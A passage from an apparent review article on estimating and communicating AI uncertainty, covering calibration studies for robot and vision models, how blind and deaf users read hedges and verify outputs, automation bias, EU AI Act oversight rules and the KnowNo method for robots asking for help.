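| Estimator | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The average success rate for every run | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on internal activity | 0.056 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.876 |

The fixed success rate had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but could not identify any failures. VLAConf ranked runs better, and its ranking helped prevent failures. When an expert controller briefly took over in the 10% of runs that VLAConf rated riskiest, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Taking over in a random 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%. But the researchers used each complete run to decide which were riskiest, so the benefit may be smaller for a robot that has to decide during a run whether it needs help.

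The evidence from a real robot arm is weaker. Over 151 runs, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Predicting each task's actual success rate on every run would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Those rates were known only after the runs, but the comparison gives no sign that VLAConf's estimates captured anything beyond the difficulty of each task.

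In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) retrained OpenVLA to make its token probabilities a better sign of failure. Each training example paired a moment from a successful run with one about equally far through a failed run of the same task. The training penalised the model unless its confidence was at least 0.2 higher in the successful run.

On 100 test runs of the longer LIBERO tasks, retraining raised the AUROC based on the least certain dimension of movement from 0.45, slightly worse than chance, to 0.73. But the robot's average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, possibly because the new probabilities also changed which movements it chose. A simple linear probe reached 0.64 without affecting the robot's behaviour, and the test was too small to show that retraining was better than the probe. Godwin did not test calibration, so the retrained scores can't yet be treated as probabilities when setting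 a threshold.

### New conditions, delay and computing cost

An estimator that works well in one setting may fail in another. With a 2-billion-parameter model, COMET had an average AUROC of 0.80 after Chun and colleagues adjusted it with a small number of examples from two of the benchmarks they used. The average was 0.69 when they adjusted it with general training data instead, and 0.59 with no adjustment.

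Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf with changes to lighting, camera position and object layout, and its Brier score was still better than the rephrasing method's. But they first refitted the Platt curve with labelled runs from each modified set of tasks. Doing the same in a new kitchen would require recording failures as well as successes there, and Godwin points out that failures on a physical robot can damage equipment or create hazards.

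The time available also limits the choice of estimator. In Chun and colleagues' timing test, which allowed long answers, comparing repeated answers took an average of 34.9 seconds, while COMET took 5.9 seconds. On a robot model, the rephrasing method took 713 milliseconds per estimate, while VLAConf took 65. Running the rephrased instructions in parallel can reduce the delay but requires more computing power.

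A half-minute delay may be acceptable for reading a medicine label, since many blind users already spend several minutes retaking photos. A live caption delayed that long would be useless, and a robot that waited 713 milliseconds for an estimate before every command could issue no more than 1.4 commands a second.

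## Telling people that an output is uncertain

Software can act on an estimate of uncertainty by itself, for example by withholding an answer, or it can show the uncertainty to the user. It does the latter through an *uncertainty signal*, which is anything in the output or interface that shows a person how much to rely on the output. Even an accurate estimate is of little use if the person misses the signal or misjudges how much uncertainty it expresses.

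### Forms of signal

Suppose an app has read a tablet's strength as 50 mg, but there is a fair chance it is 5 mg. The app could answer "probably 50 mg", "50 mg, 70% sure" or "50 mg or 5 mg". It could also underline the number on screen, speak it more slowly, or make the phone vibrate. Some of these don't work when the user hears the output instead of reading it, or when the output never pauses.

| Signal | Output read aloud | Continuous output, such as captions or live guidance |
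|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | Works, and adds only a word or two | Tiresome if frequent |
| Percentage | Works, but takes longer to say | Too slow for most sentences |
| Alternatives | Two are manageable, nine are hard to remember | Practical for a word, not for a scene |
| Highlighting | Lost, unless the voice changes too | Suits captions if marks are sparse |
| Tone of voice | Adds little time, but is easy to miss | Possible, but largely untested |
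| Vibration | Leaves hearing free, but can't identify the doubtful word | Suits a simple alert |

Very short answers leave even fewer ways to express uncertainty. "Probably clear" is still quick to hear, but a list of alternatives may take longer than the answer itself.

Human speakers convey doubt partly through their voices. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists the usual signs, which include a delay before answering, more pauses, slower speech and a rising pitch at the end. A synthetic voice that reads everything the same way omits these signs, but software can add some of them. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) tested spoken weather forecasts in which the voice slowed hedging words to 65% of normal speed and slightly lowered their pitch. The 218 participants used the forecasts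 to decide whether to salt icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. The spoken forecasts led to riskier decisions. Every spoken version had the slowed words, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. Unlike a reader, a listener can't look back at a hedge.

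In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) suggest marking doubtful claims about live video with a higher pitch, a softer voice or a questioning sound, but they have not tested this. In Stokes and colleagues' experiment, voices that were high for the speaker's gender made listeners slightly more confident in their decisions, so a higher pitch might not convey doubt.

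Vibration interferes much less than sound with a blind person's perception of their surroundings, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Assistive Systems for Visually Impaired People* (2025), although prolonged use drains the battery. The bigger difficulty may be confusion with other signals, since *How Can Haptic Feedback Assist People with Blind and Low Vision (BLV)* (2024) found that 14 of 26 touch-based guidance or navigation systems already use vibration. A pedestrian using such a system would have to tell a buzz that means "turn left" from one that means "this may be wrong".

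### Nine descriptions of one image

Some blind people check a description by running the same photo through several apps. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that automates this comparison. It prompts GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe an image three times each. Another model then splits the nine descriptions into claims and groups those about the same thing. The prototype needs only the models' text, so it works with commercial models.

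The user can read the result in two forms. A merged description puts the alternatives side by side, as in a coffee table with a "marble or glass or wood top". A shorter summary lists what the models agree on, what they disagree on, and what only some of them mention.

The researchers tested these formats with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions. Each participant examined nine images, chosen because they were hard to interpret, badly photographed or open to different opinions. Participants got a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with the summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed false, impossible to confirm from the image, or a matter of opinion.

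| What participants flagged | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims the image could not confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the summaries as with a single description, including correct claims they flagged by mistake. Mistaken flags rose from 5 to 13 but fell from 21% to 11% of all flags. One participant doubted a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it.

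The comparison somewhat favors the summaries, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one and so gave participants more to find. The study does not report how many errors they missed. It does show that participants used disagreement between descriptions, which was the reason for about 95% of flags when they had several. With only one, they mostly complained of missing detail or noticed tentative wording. One participant trusted a description of a bar chart because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it was among the most error-prone descriptions in the study.

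Average reliability ratings fell from 5.8 out of 7 for a single description to 4.8 for the list and 3.9 for the summaries. Lower trust was reasonable because the images were chosen to cause disagreement. The experiment did not include clear, easy photos, for which the same drop would have been a drawback.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Thirteen found the full list of descriptions too much to process, since a screen reader reads it line by line and the user has to remember each description. Participants disagreed about how to show the level of support for a claim. Five preferred the names of the models, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator, and two liked phrases such as "moderately supported".

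Those percentages are the share of descriptions that mention a detail, and are easy to misread as the chance that the detail is correct. In one of the prototype's examples, the marble top has 56% support because five of the nine descriptions mention marble, including all three from GPT-4o and two of the three from Gemini. A television in the same room gets 33% because only Gemini's descriptions mention it, although no description states that it was absent.

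Agreement between models can also give false reassurance. One participant felt "pretty secure" about whatever appeared under agreements, but a dose that all three models misread would appear there too. Agreement is therefore a much weaker reason to trust a claim than disagreement is to doubt it.

### How people read hedges and percentages

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment on hedging, run in September 2023. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant, adapted from real Copilot answers, and half of these answers were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers placed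 the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
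| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reduced reliance on the AI and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

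Random hedges helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution was useful. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, a hedge cut participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower their accuracy on the hedged answers by about nine percentage points. A good model's hedges therefore reduce accuracy unless they fall mainly on its wrong answers.

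Small changes in wording also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer after seeing its opening words. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Changing "pretty sure" to "pretty certain" raised the rate by 28 points, which few developers would expect.

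How much people rely on an answer also depends on the language it is in. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the opening words of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may treat them as politeness instead of doubt.

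Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on plain statements, with no marker of confidence, than on strongly worded ones. A plain statement such as "The tablet is 50 mg" therefore works as a claim of near certainty.

A hedge conveys a range of confidence levels to a reader, not a single number. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 560 expressions could convey. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful expressions as more confident than other groups did, while Japanese speakers read the most confident expressions as less confident. A system that always equates "probably" with 70% and translates the word into each user's language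 would therefore convey different levels of doubt to different users.

A percentage can show people how uncertain an output is, but its accuracy depends on how it was produced. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, token probabilities were the best calibrated of four signals, followed by agreement among repeated answers, the models' hedges and, last, the percentages that models wrote. A user who asks for a percentage may therefore get a precise figure that is badly wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

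An app can take its confidence figure from a separate estimator and use the language model only to phrase it. The developer would still have to test the phrasing with users in each language the app supports. If no estimator works well enough, leaving out the number is better than showing a misleading one.

### Marking doubtful words in captions

Captioning software could underline words with low confidence scores, much as a sign-language interpreter can tell a deaf person about a missed word. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested this idea with nine speech recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. For each transcript, they used the confidence cut-off that worked best, which a live system couldn't do because finding it requires knowing where the errors are. Even so, depending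 on the recogniser, only 41–55% of the marked words were wrong, and only 36–64% of the wrong words were marked. Words that the recogniser left out had no score, so the software could not mark them.

Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 hearing German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while the audio played. Participants removed 47% of the errors when no words were marked, 48% when the software marked about 4% of the words, and 45% when it marked 13–21%. At the recordings' average speed, the lower rate would produce a mark about every ten seconds and the higher rate one every two or three seconds. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they ignored them after a while.

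These participants could hear the audio, so they had better evidence than the marks. A deaf reader might benefit more from a correct mark but is less likely to recognise a false one. Kuhn and colleagues summarise earlier studies with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, which gave mixed results. People were keen on marked captions before trying them, but then found them neither useful nor disruptive, and some preferred plain text. In another study, highlighting the words that were probably right improved readers' confidence and comprehension.

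The deaf and hard-of-hearing students in *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) preferred red squiggly lines to plain underlining to mark uncertainty, because they knew squiggly lines from word processors. Some suggested emoticons. A familiar mark may be easier to notice, but it can't make up for a confidence score that is wrong half the time.

### Fewer signals, tied to a decision

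The caption experiment supports the common objection that people stop noticing uncertainty signals when they are frequent. The Japanese results point the same way, although habits of politeness in a language differ from growing used to one device. Nobody in these studies used a signal for months, so the studies can't show how quickly a good one would lose its effect.

Signals of uncertainty also slow people down. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions where the system used impersonal hedges and 1.84 minutes on questions where it did not hedge. The extra time is worthwhile only if they use it to check a wrong answer, and someone crossing a road doesn't have time to check.

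Both objections are weaker if the system signals only the doubts that matter. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of showing doubt about long written answers. One labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other ranked specific doubtful points and explained what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people used both to prepare material for a teammate, with a limit of five checks each time. With the ranked points, they finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8 and wasted an average of 0.13 checks on correct statements instead of 1.75. Their judgements of what was correct did not improve significantly.

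Six participants worried that the ranking fragmented their reading or drew attention away from the unmarked text, and one admitted to not reading that text very carefully. Since people already rely heavily on statements that express no doubt, a system that marks only some uncertain statements may make errors in the unmarked ones harder to catch. Its developers therefore need to measure how many errors it leaves unmarked as well as how many of its marks are correct.

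A medicine app could apply the same idea by ignoring disagreement about the colour of the box and reporting doubt about the medicine's strength. The app would need to know something about what the user is trying to do, which the user's question often provides. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users filter out trivial differences, and *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* recommends settings that let people adjust an assistant's behaviour to the task.

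The signal is even more useful if it includes a next step. "Glare is hiding the strength, so tilt the box away from the light" takes little longer to hear than "50 mg, 70% sure", and it gives the user a way to resolve the uncertainty. Such advice worked for the man in Chang and colleagues' study, but it helps only when the photo is causing the uncertainty. If the print is sharp and the model's answer is still uncertain, it would be better for the app to suggest asking a pharmacist than taking another photo.

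Uncertainty signals attached to statements can't cover what the model leaves out. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind and low-vision people listened to scripted descriptions of 3D models, asked questions and rebuilt the objects in clay. The descriptions gave them a general impression, but not enough detail to specify a design change, which depended on features they hadn't known to ask about. Similarly, a description of a medicine box may be accurate and need no hedges, yet omit a warning printed on the side. An app for medicine labels could work through a fixed list, such as name, strength, expiry date and warnings, and report "not visible" for anything the photo doesn't show.

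## Human checking of outputs before they are used

An app that reads a pill's strength as "50 mg, 70% sure" leaves the user to decide whether the reading is correct. A robot that displays its plan and waits for approval also relies on a person to judge its output. These checks make the output safer only if the person can notice when it is wrong.

### What a useful check needs

The person checking an output needs information that did not come from the model, because the answer alone can't show that it is wrong. They also need time to compare the two before the output takes effect, the skill to recognise a mistake, and the power to stop or undo the action. If one of these is missing, the others may not help. Suppose a carer has to approve a robot's plan for working in a client's kitchen, but she has never seen the kitchen and has only the robot's own list of objects. If the list wrongly includes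 a dishwasher, she could study the plan for an hour and still approve it.

| Arrangement | Outside information | Time | Skill | Power to stop or undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a robot's written plan | Good if the person knows or can see the room | Usually enough | Easy for a missing object, hard for a hidden hazard | Complete until the robot moves |
| Confirming a decoded sentence | Excellent, since the user knows what they meant | A few seconds, which slows conversation | Reading the sentence closely | Complete until the voice speaks |
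| Supervising continuous control | Good if the person watches the scene itself | Often a second or less | Recognising a wrong movement early | A stop control, but no way to undo a spill |

Plan approval works best against errors that are visible in the text. A householder without a dishwasher will notice the mistake in "put the knives in the dishwasher". The contaminated salad in Lu and colleagues' simulated kitchen is harder to catch, because each step looks reasonable and the reader has to remember what the chopping board last touched. Approval also can't catch a missed grasp, which happens after the plan is approved, and a vision-language-action model produces no plan to approve.

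When someone speaks through a brain implant, only they can properly check the language model's output before it is used, but they may be too tired or hurried to do so.

People have the least time to check outputs when a model controls a device continuously. If a gripper moves at 30 centimetres a second and its supervisor needs one second to notice a wrong movement and press a stop button, the gripper travels another 30 centimetres, which is enough to knock over a glass. Slowing it to 5 centimetres a second would reduce that distance to 5 centimetres. The error may also not be visible until late in the movement, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where robot arms moved competently towards the wrong object.

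### How blind people check a description

A blind person can't compare a description with the picture, but often has other evidence. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States about how they verify their apps' outputs. One had low vision and the rest were blind, about half of them with some light perception. Before the interviews, the researchers asked each participant for examples of outputs they were confident in, unsure of and doubtful about.

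Several participants relied on touch and sound. One could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. When an app described an item as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", another participant felt the cellophane and recognised a supermarket pack of corn on the cob. A third doubted that a shirt was light blue because the material felt like that of their lavender shirt. These checks are valuable because they don't depend on the photo, but they work only on things the person has handled before.

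Participants caught other mistakes from context. They mentally corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" and "Heetos" to "Cheetos" without needing to check. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and knew that the bar didn't sell some of the brands in the description. But context doesn't help people catch an error that fits it. Seeing AI told one participant to complete some paperwork by October 1st, which sounded plausible, but the "10/01" on the form meant January 10th.

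Participants also tried second apps, with mixed results. One photographed a room and got a clock from one app and a hat from another, which showed that the answer was uncertain but not what was in the room. Another knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't use Seeing AI to check because the buttons had symbols instead of text. A third participant used a better test, a phone call, which is easy and harmless and doesn't depend on a camera. The participant had asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, then dialled the number and reached the school counsellor.

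Participants asked sighted people they trusted about important matters and whoever was nearby about minor ones. One participant doubted a description of a vending machine in a staff room and asked a colleague, who confirmed that the machine was there. Others avoided AI for tasks that were hard to verify, such as looking for stains on clothes.

Alharbi and colleagues recorded a wide range of methods but did not measure how well they work. The interviews took place in September and October 2023, and only seven participants had used Be My AI, the one app in the study built on a large language model. Most of the examples therefore concern older software, whose mistakes were often easy to notice because they produced garbled text such as "Heetos". A language model is less likely to produce such text, so its mistakes may be harder to notice.

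### How many errors people catch

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how often checking succeeds. They sent 15 grocery products and a phone running their own recognition app to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. Participants photographed each product twice, in two rounds, and each time heard a label and said whether it was right and how sure they were. When the app had low confidence, it answered "Don't know" and participants took another photo, so they judged only labels that had passed the app's confidence test.

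The app's labels were right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of the errors and rarely rejected a correct label. In the second round they decided faster than in the first (4.2 seconds instead of 6.8) but were no better at catching errors (46% instead of 51%). Their checking reduced the share of wrong labels from about one in four overall to about one in seven among the labels they accepted.

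Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which labels were wrong. They were certain or very certain about 90% of the labels they correctly accepted and 84% of those they incorrectly accepted. Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify, but nobody had told them about the errors they had missed.

Many of the products felt alike. Cola and diet cola come in the same can, for example, although a carton of broth sounds different from a can of diced tomatoes. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app called two cans of flavoured water apricot, after the experimenter had said that one was mango. In these cases participants had the time and skill to check the label and the power to reject it, but they lacked the outside information they needed to tell whether it was wrong.

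The 49% catch rate is an average for one set of products, and individual results varied widely. The app was an image classifier that chose from 15 labels, not a language model that could describe a can in a paragraph. People may catch more errors at home because they remember what they bought, or fewer because, unlike these participants, they do not know the possible answers and have not been asked to look for mistakes. When interviewed about the apps they normally used, participants most often said that they never verified the output. A catch rate near one half would be well below the 81% required for the medicine app in the earlier worked example.

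### A spoken claim that a finger can test

Most of these checks require a second object, app or person. *TouchingSpace*, a map for use before a trip, puts a language model's claims and the means of checking them in one place. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it turns an ordinary laptop trackpad into a map of the area within 400 metres of a chosen place. Each point on the pad corresponds to a fixed point on the map. A hum grows louder as the user's finger approaches a building. When the finger enters the building, the pad vibrates and a voice speaks its name. The user can also hold down a key and ask the language model about anything on the map.

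If the model's answer places a market to the east, the user can slide a finger east to check. One of the 14 blind and low-vision participants did this, then asked which building the direction was measured from. Eight participants used touch to check something in the model's answers, and ten asked the model about something they had found by touch. The check takes seconds and leaves the user in control, but it can fail. Another participant, told that four places lay to the northwest, passed over one without counting it and couldn't tell whether the mistake was hers or the model's.

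Users can check only claims about location by touch. They can't feel whether a restaurant serves vegan food or a shop has closed, and 13 of the 14 participants asked questions of that sort. One participant rejected the model's answer about a dish because he had eaten at the restaurant. Before the study, Liu and colleagues found that the model answered 83% of 393 test questions correctly, with at least 95% on direction and distance from the finger. They took the correct answers from the map's geometry, so the test didn't measure how often the model was wrong about menus or opening hours, where users most needed another source.

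The pad and the model use the same map data, so checking the model's output by touch can catch a misreading of the map but not an error in the map itself. If the data put a pharmacy on the wrong side of the street, the pad will vibrate there and the model will give the same wrong location. The error would go unnoticed until someone made the trip.

### Automation bias

People can miss an error even when they have the information to catch it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Some participants also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed, participants with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same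 events among those without it. Participants with the aid also often followed its advice when the gauges contradicted it.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, people who saw a wrong answer from a language model did far worse than people who had no AI, even though both groups could search the web.

Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind users of chatbots and Be My AI and found several reasons why people skip checks. Participants tried to verify anything medical, financial or public, but tolerated errors in personal matters. Some felt that they no longer had to check the facts when an answer linked to sources. Even those sceptical of chatbots tended to trust Be My AI, partly because its descriptions were detailed and partly because they valued not having to ask a sighted person.

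When a description was wrong, participants also tended to blame themselves, and all of them first suspected the photo. In one sample picture, Be My AI consistently swapped the objects in a man's hands, and a participant wondered whether the upload had reversed the image, but it had not. Suspecting the photo is sensible because poor photos do cause many errors, but a user who blames the photo every time will never learn to distrust the model.

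Some participants questioned the model instead. One asked Be My AI whether the dog in the picture was really a Rottweiler and got a confident yes. He then asked it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, and the model replied that it had assumed this because of the white cane. Asking for reasons can therefore uncover a guess, but it is not an independent check, because the answer comes from the same model and the same photo. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked Be My AI whether a "hiking pole" was actually a white cane, and the model kept calling it a hiking pole.

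### When errors are rare

People also get worse at checking when there is seldom anything to find. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Besides tiredness, rarity itself leads people to miss things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

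If people checked a model's outputs in the same way, they would miss a larger share of its errors as the model improved. With errors in 10% of outputs, 1.6 in every 100 outputs would be wrong and go unnoticed. With errors in 1% of outputs, the figure would be 0.3. A tenfold drop in the model's errors would therefore reduce the number that reach the user only about fivefold. The better model would still be clearly safer, but it would be a mistake to assume that people would catch the same share of its errors.

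Rarity can't explain why Hong and Kacorri's participants missed errors, because about a quarter of the labels in the test were wrong. They mostly needed better evidence, whereas Wolfe's participants already had the evidence in front of them. These problems need different remedies, so a developer should find out why people miss errors before adding warnings or training.

### Approving everything or reviewing a selection

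If a device requires approval for every action, its user is likely to check badly, because each request interrupts them and "yes" is almost always the right answer. After a few hundred requests, they may press "yes" more to end the interruption than because they have checked the action.

Selective review gives a reviewer more time for each output by having her check fewer of them. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has 100 minutes and 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain errors. If she checks them all, she has six seconds for each. If she checks only the 100 that a confidence estimate rates most doubtful, and these include 15 of the errors, she has a minute for each, and about one in seven contains an error. If she catches 90% of those errors, she stops 13 or 14. To stop as many by checking all 1,000 outputs, she would have to catch about 68% of the errors at six seconds per output.

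The other five errors go through unchecked. They are likely to include mistakes that the model makes every time, because confidence estimates are worst at detecting those. The developer can also require review based on the consequences of an error, so that a person confirms every output about a dose but none about a cushion. A reviewer can also check a random sample of the outputs that the estimate passed. This finds errors slowly, since a sample of 50 from the remaining 900 would contain an error only about one time in four, but without it nobody would know what the selection misses.

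In simulation, an expert controller helped a robot much more when it took over the runs that VLAConf rated riskiest than when it took over runs at random. Unlike a person, a controller doesn't get bored, so the result doesn't show how well a person would handle the selected runs.

Designers can also ask people to give their own answer before they hear the model's. For example, a blind user could guess by touch which can she is holding, then hear the model's label. Liu and colleagues cite research on a visual task in which the designs that most reduced overreliance were among the least popular. Guessing first is probably too much trouble for cans of soup, but it may be worthwhile for two medicines that she keeps in similar bottles.

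### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of this kind. It requires the provider of a *high-risk* system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the same article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

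These duties are fairly thorough about the overseer's skill and power to stop the system, but neither article expressly requires that the overseer have evidence from outside the system. A provider could therefore offer a clear display, a trained operator and a stop button but give the operator nothing to compare the output against.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August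 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

Even then, Article 14 will probably not reach most apps that describe scenes or caption speech for private users. Annex III does not list these uses. The product route mainly covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, when product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Under the European Union regulation, a system intended solely for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. An app that its maker sells for a medical purpose could fall under medical device law, and whether Article 14 applies would then depend on the app's risk class. A person who uses an app privately is not a "deployer" under the Act and has no duty to oversee it.

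Many robots count as machinery, which the amendment moved out of the full high-risk regime. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including those on oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Some household appliances fall under other product laws.

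Of these uses, an implanted speech device is the most likely to come under Article 14, because medical device law is still in the part of Annex I to which the high-risk rules apply, and implants need outside assessment. Its user is also the person best able to check the output, so the law will apply where human checking is already strongest and do little for a blind person using a general-purpose app.

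### Who does the work of checking

Alharbi and colleagues admire the skill this checking takes but object to treating all of it as the user's job. They draw on disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's concept of *misfitting*, a mismatch between a person's body and a world built for other bodies. A wheelchair user misfits a building that has only stairs, but not one with a lift. On this view, a blind person misfits an app trained mainly on sighted people's photos, and that mismatch creates the work of repeating scans, making phone calls and asking neighbours.

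People whose languages and belongings are rare in the training data have more checking to do, because they face more errors and have fewer apps to compare. One participant's app couldn't read Korean, and another's described a traditional Cambodian dancer on a T-shirt as an animal. A third participant spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican shop, but the app didn't recognise it.

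Asking users to report mistakes can add to their burden. One participant enjoyed correcting Be My AI and believed this improved it, but a correction in a chat may not affect other conversations. Another thought companies should pay users for this effort through interviews or surveys. Alharbi and colleagues recommend paid audits by disabled people and better guidance for aiming the camera. Both would move work from users to developers, who can fix a fault once for everyone.

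The objection doesn't imply that someone else should approve every answer, which would reduce users' privacy and make them wait. Most of Hong and Kacorri's participants preferred to review photos and errors without sighted help, and many blind people choose AI so that nobody else sees their letters. Human help on request leaves the choice with the user. Volunteers provide it through Be My Eyes, and trained agents provide it through Aira, a paid service that 16 of Alharbi and colleagues' participants had used.

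A human helper can also answer follow-up questions and give directions. One participant valued being able to "interrogate that description", for instance by asking whether a blue was dark or light. Another found an Aira agent's directions for moving the camera much more useful than an app's reports of which edges it could detect. Human helpers can misread labels too, and a volunteer may know nothing about medicines, so a pharmacist is the better choice for checking a dose.

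What an app sends to a human helper affects how much the helper can add. If it sends the photo with the model's answer, the helper may glance at a blurred "5" and agree that it is 50 mg. If it sends the live camera view and only the user's question, the helper has to read the box, and can ask the user to turn it towards the light.

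## Stopping a device: requests for help and independent limits

If a robot asks about every action, people soon approve without looking, so the robot has to choose when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced the best-known method for this, KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). KnowNo works only when the model's scores show some doubt, so a device also needs limits that don't depend on the model.

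### From a list of actions to a question

Ren and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. Software gives the language model the instruction, a list of detected objects and some sample plans from other scenes. The model writes four different next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here".

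The software then turns the list into a multiple-choice question, labels each action with a letter, and records the probability that the model gives each letter. Each letter is a single token, so an action doesn't get a lower score for having a long description, which would happen if the software multiplied the probabilities of all the words.

Every action whose probability reaches a cutoff goes into a set. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the right action or halts the robot if none is right. For example, if there are two bowls on the counter, the actions for both may reach the cutoff, and the robot asks which bowl to use.

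### Where the cutoff comes from

KnowNo sets its cutoff by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to build sets of options containing the right one at a chosen rate. Developers collect N past situations, the calibration cases, and label the right action in each. They then give each case a score:

s = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right action

A high score means that the model gave the right action little chance. The developers choose an error allowance, ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position

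k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, an option enters the set when its probability is at least 1 − q.

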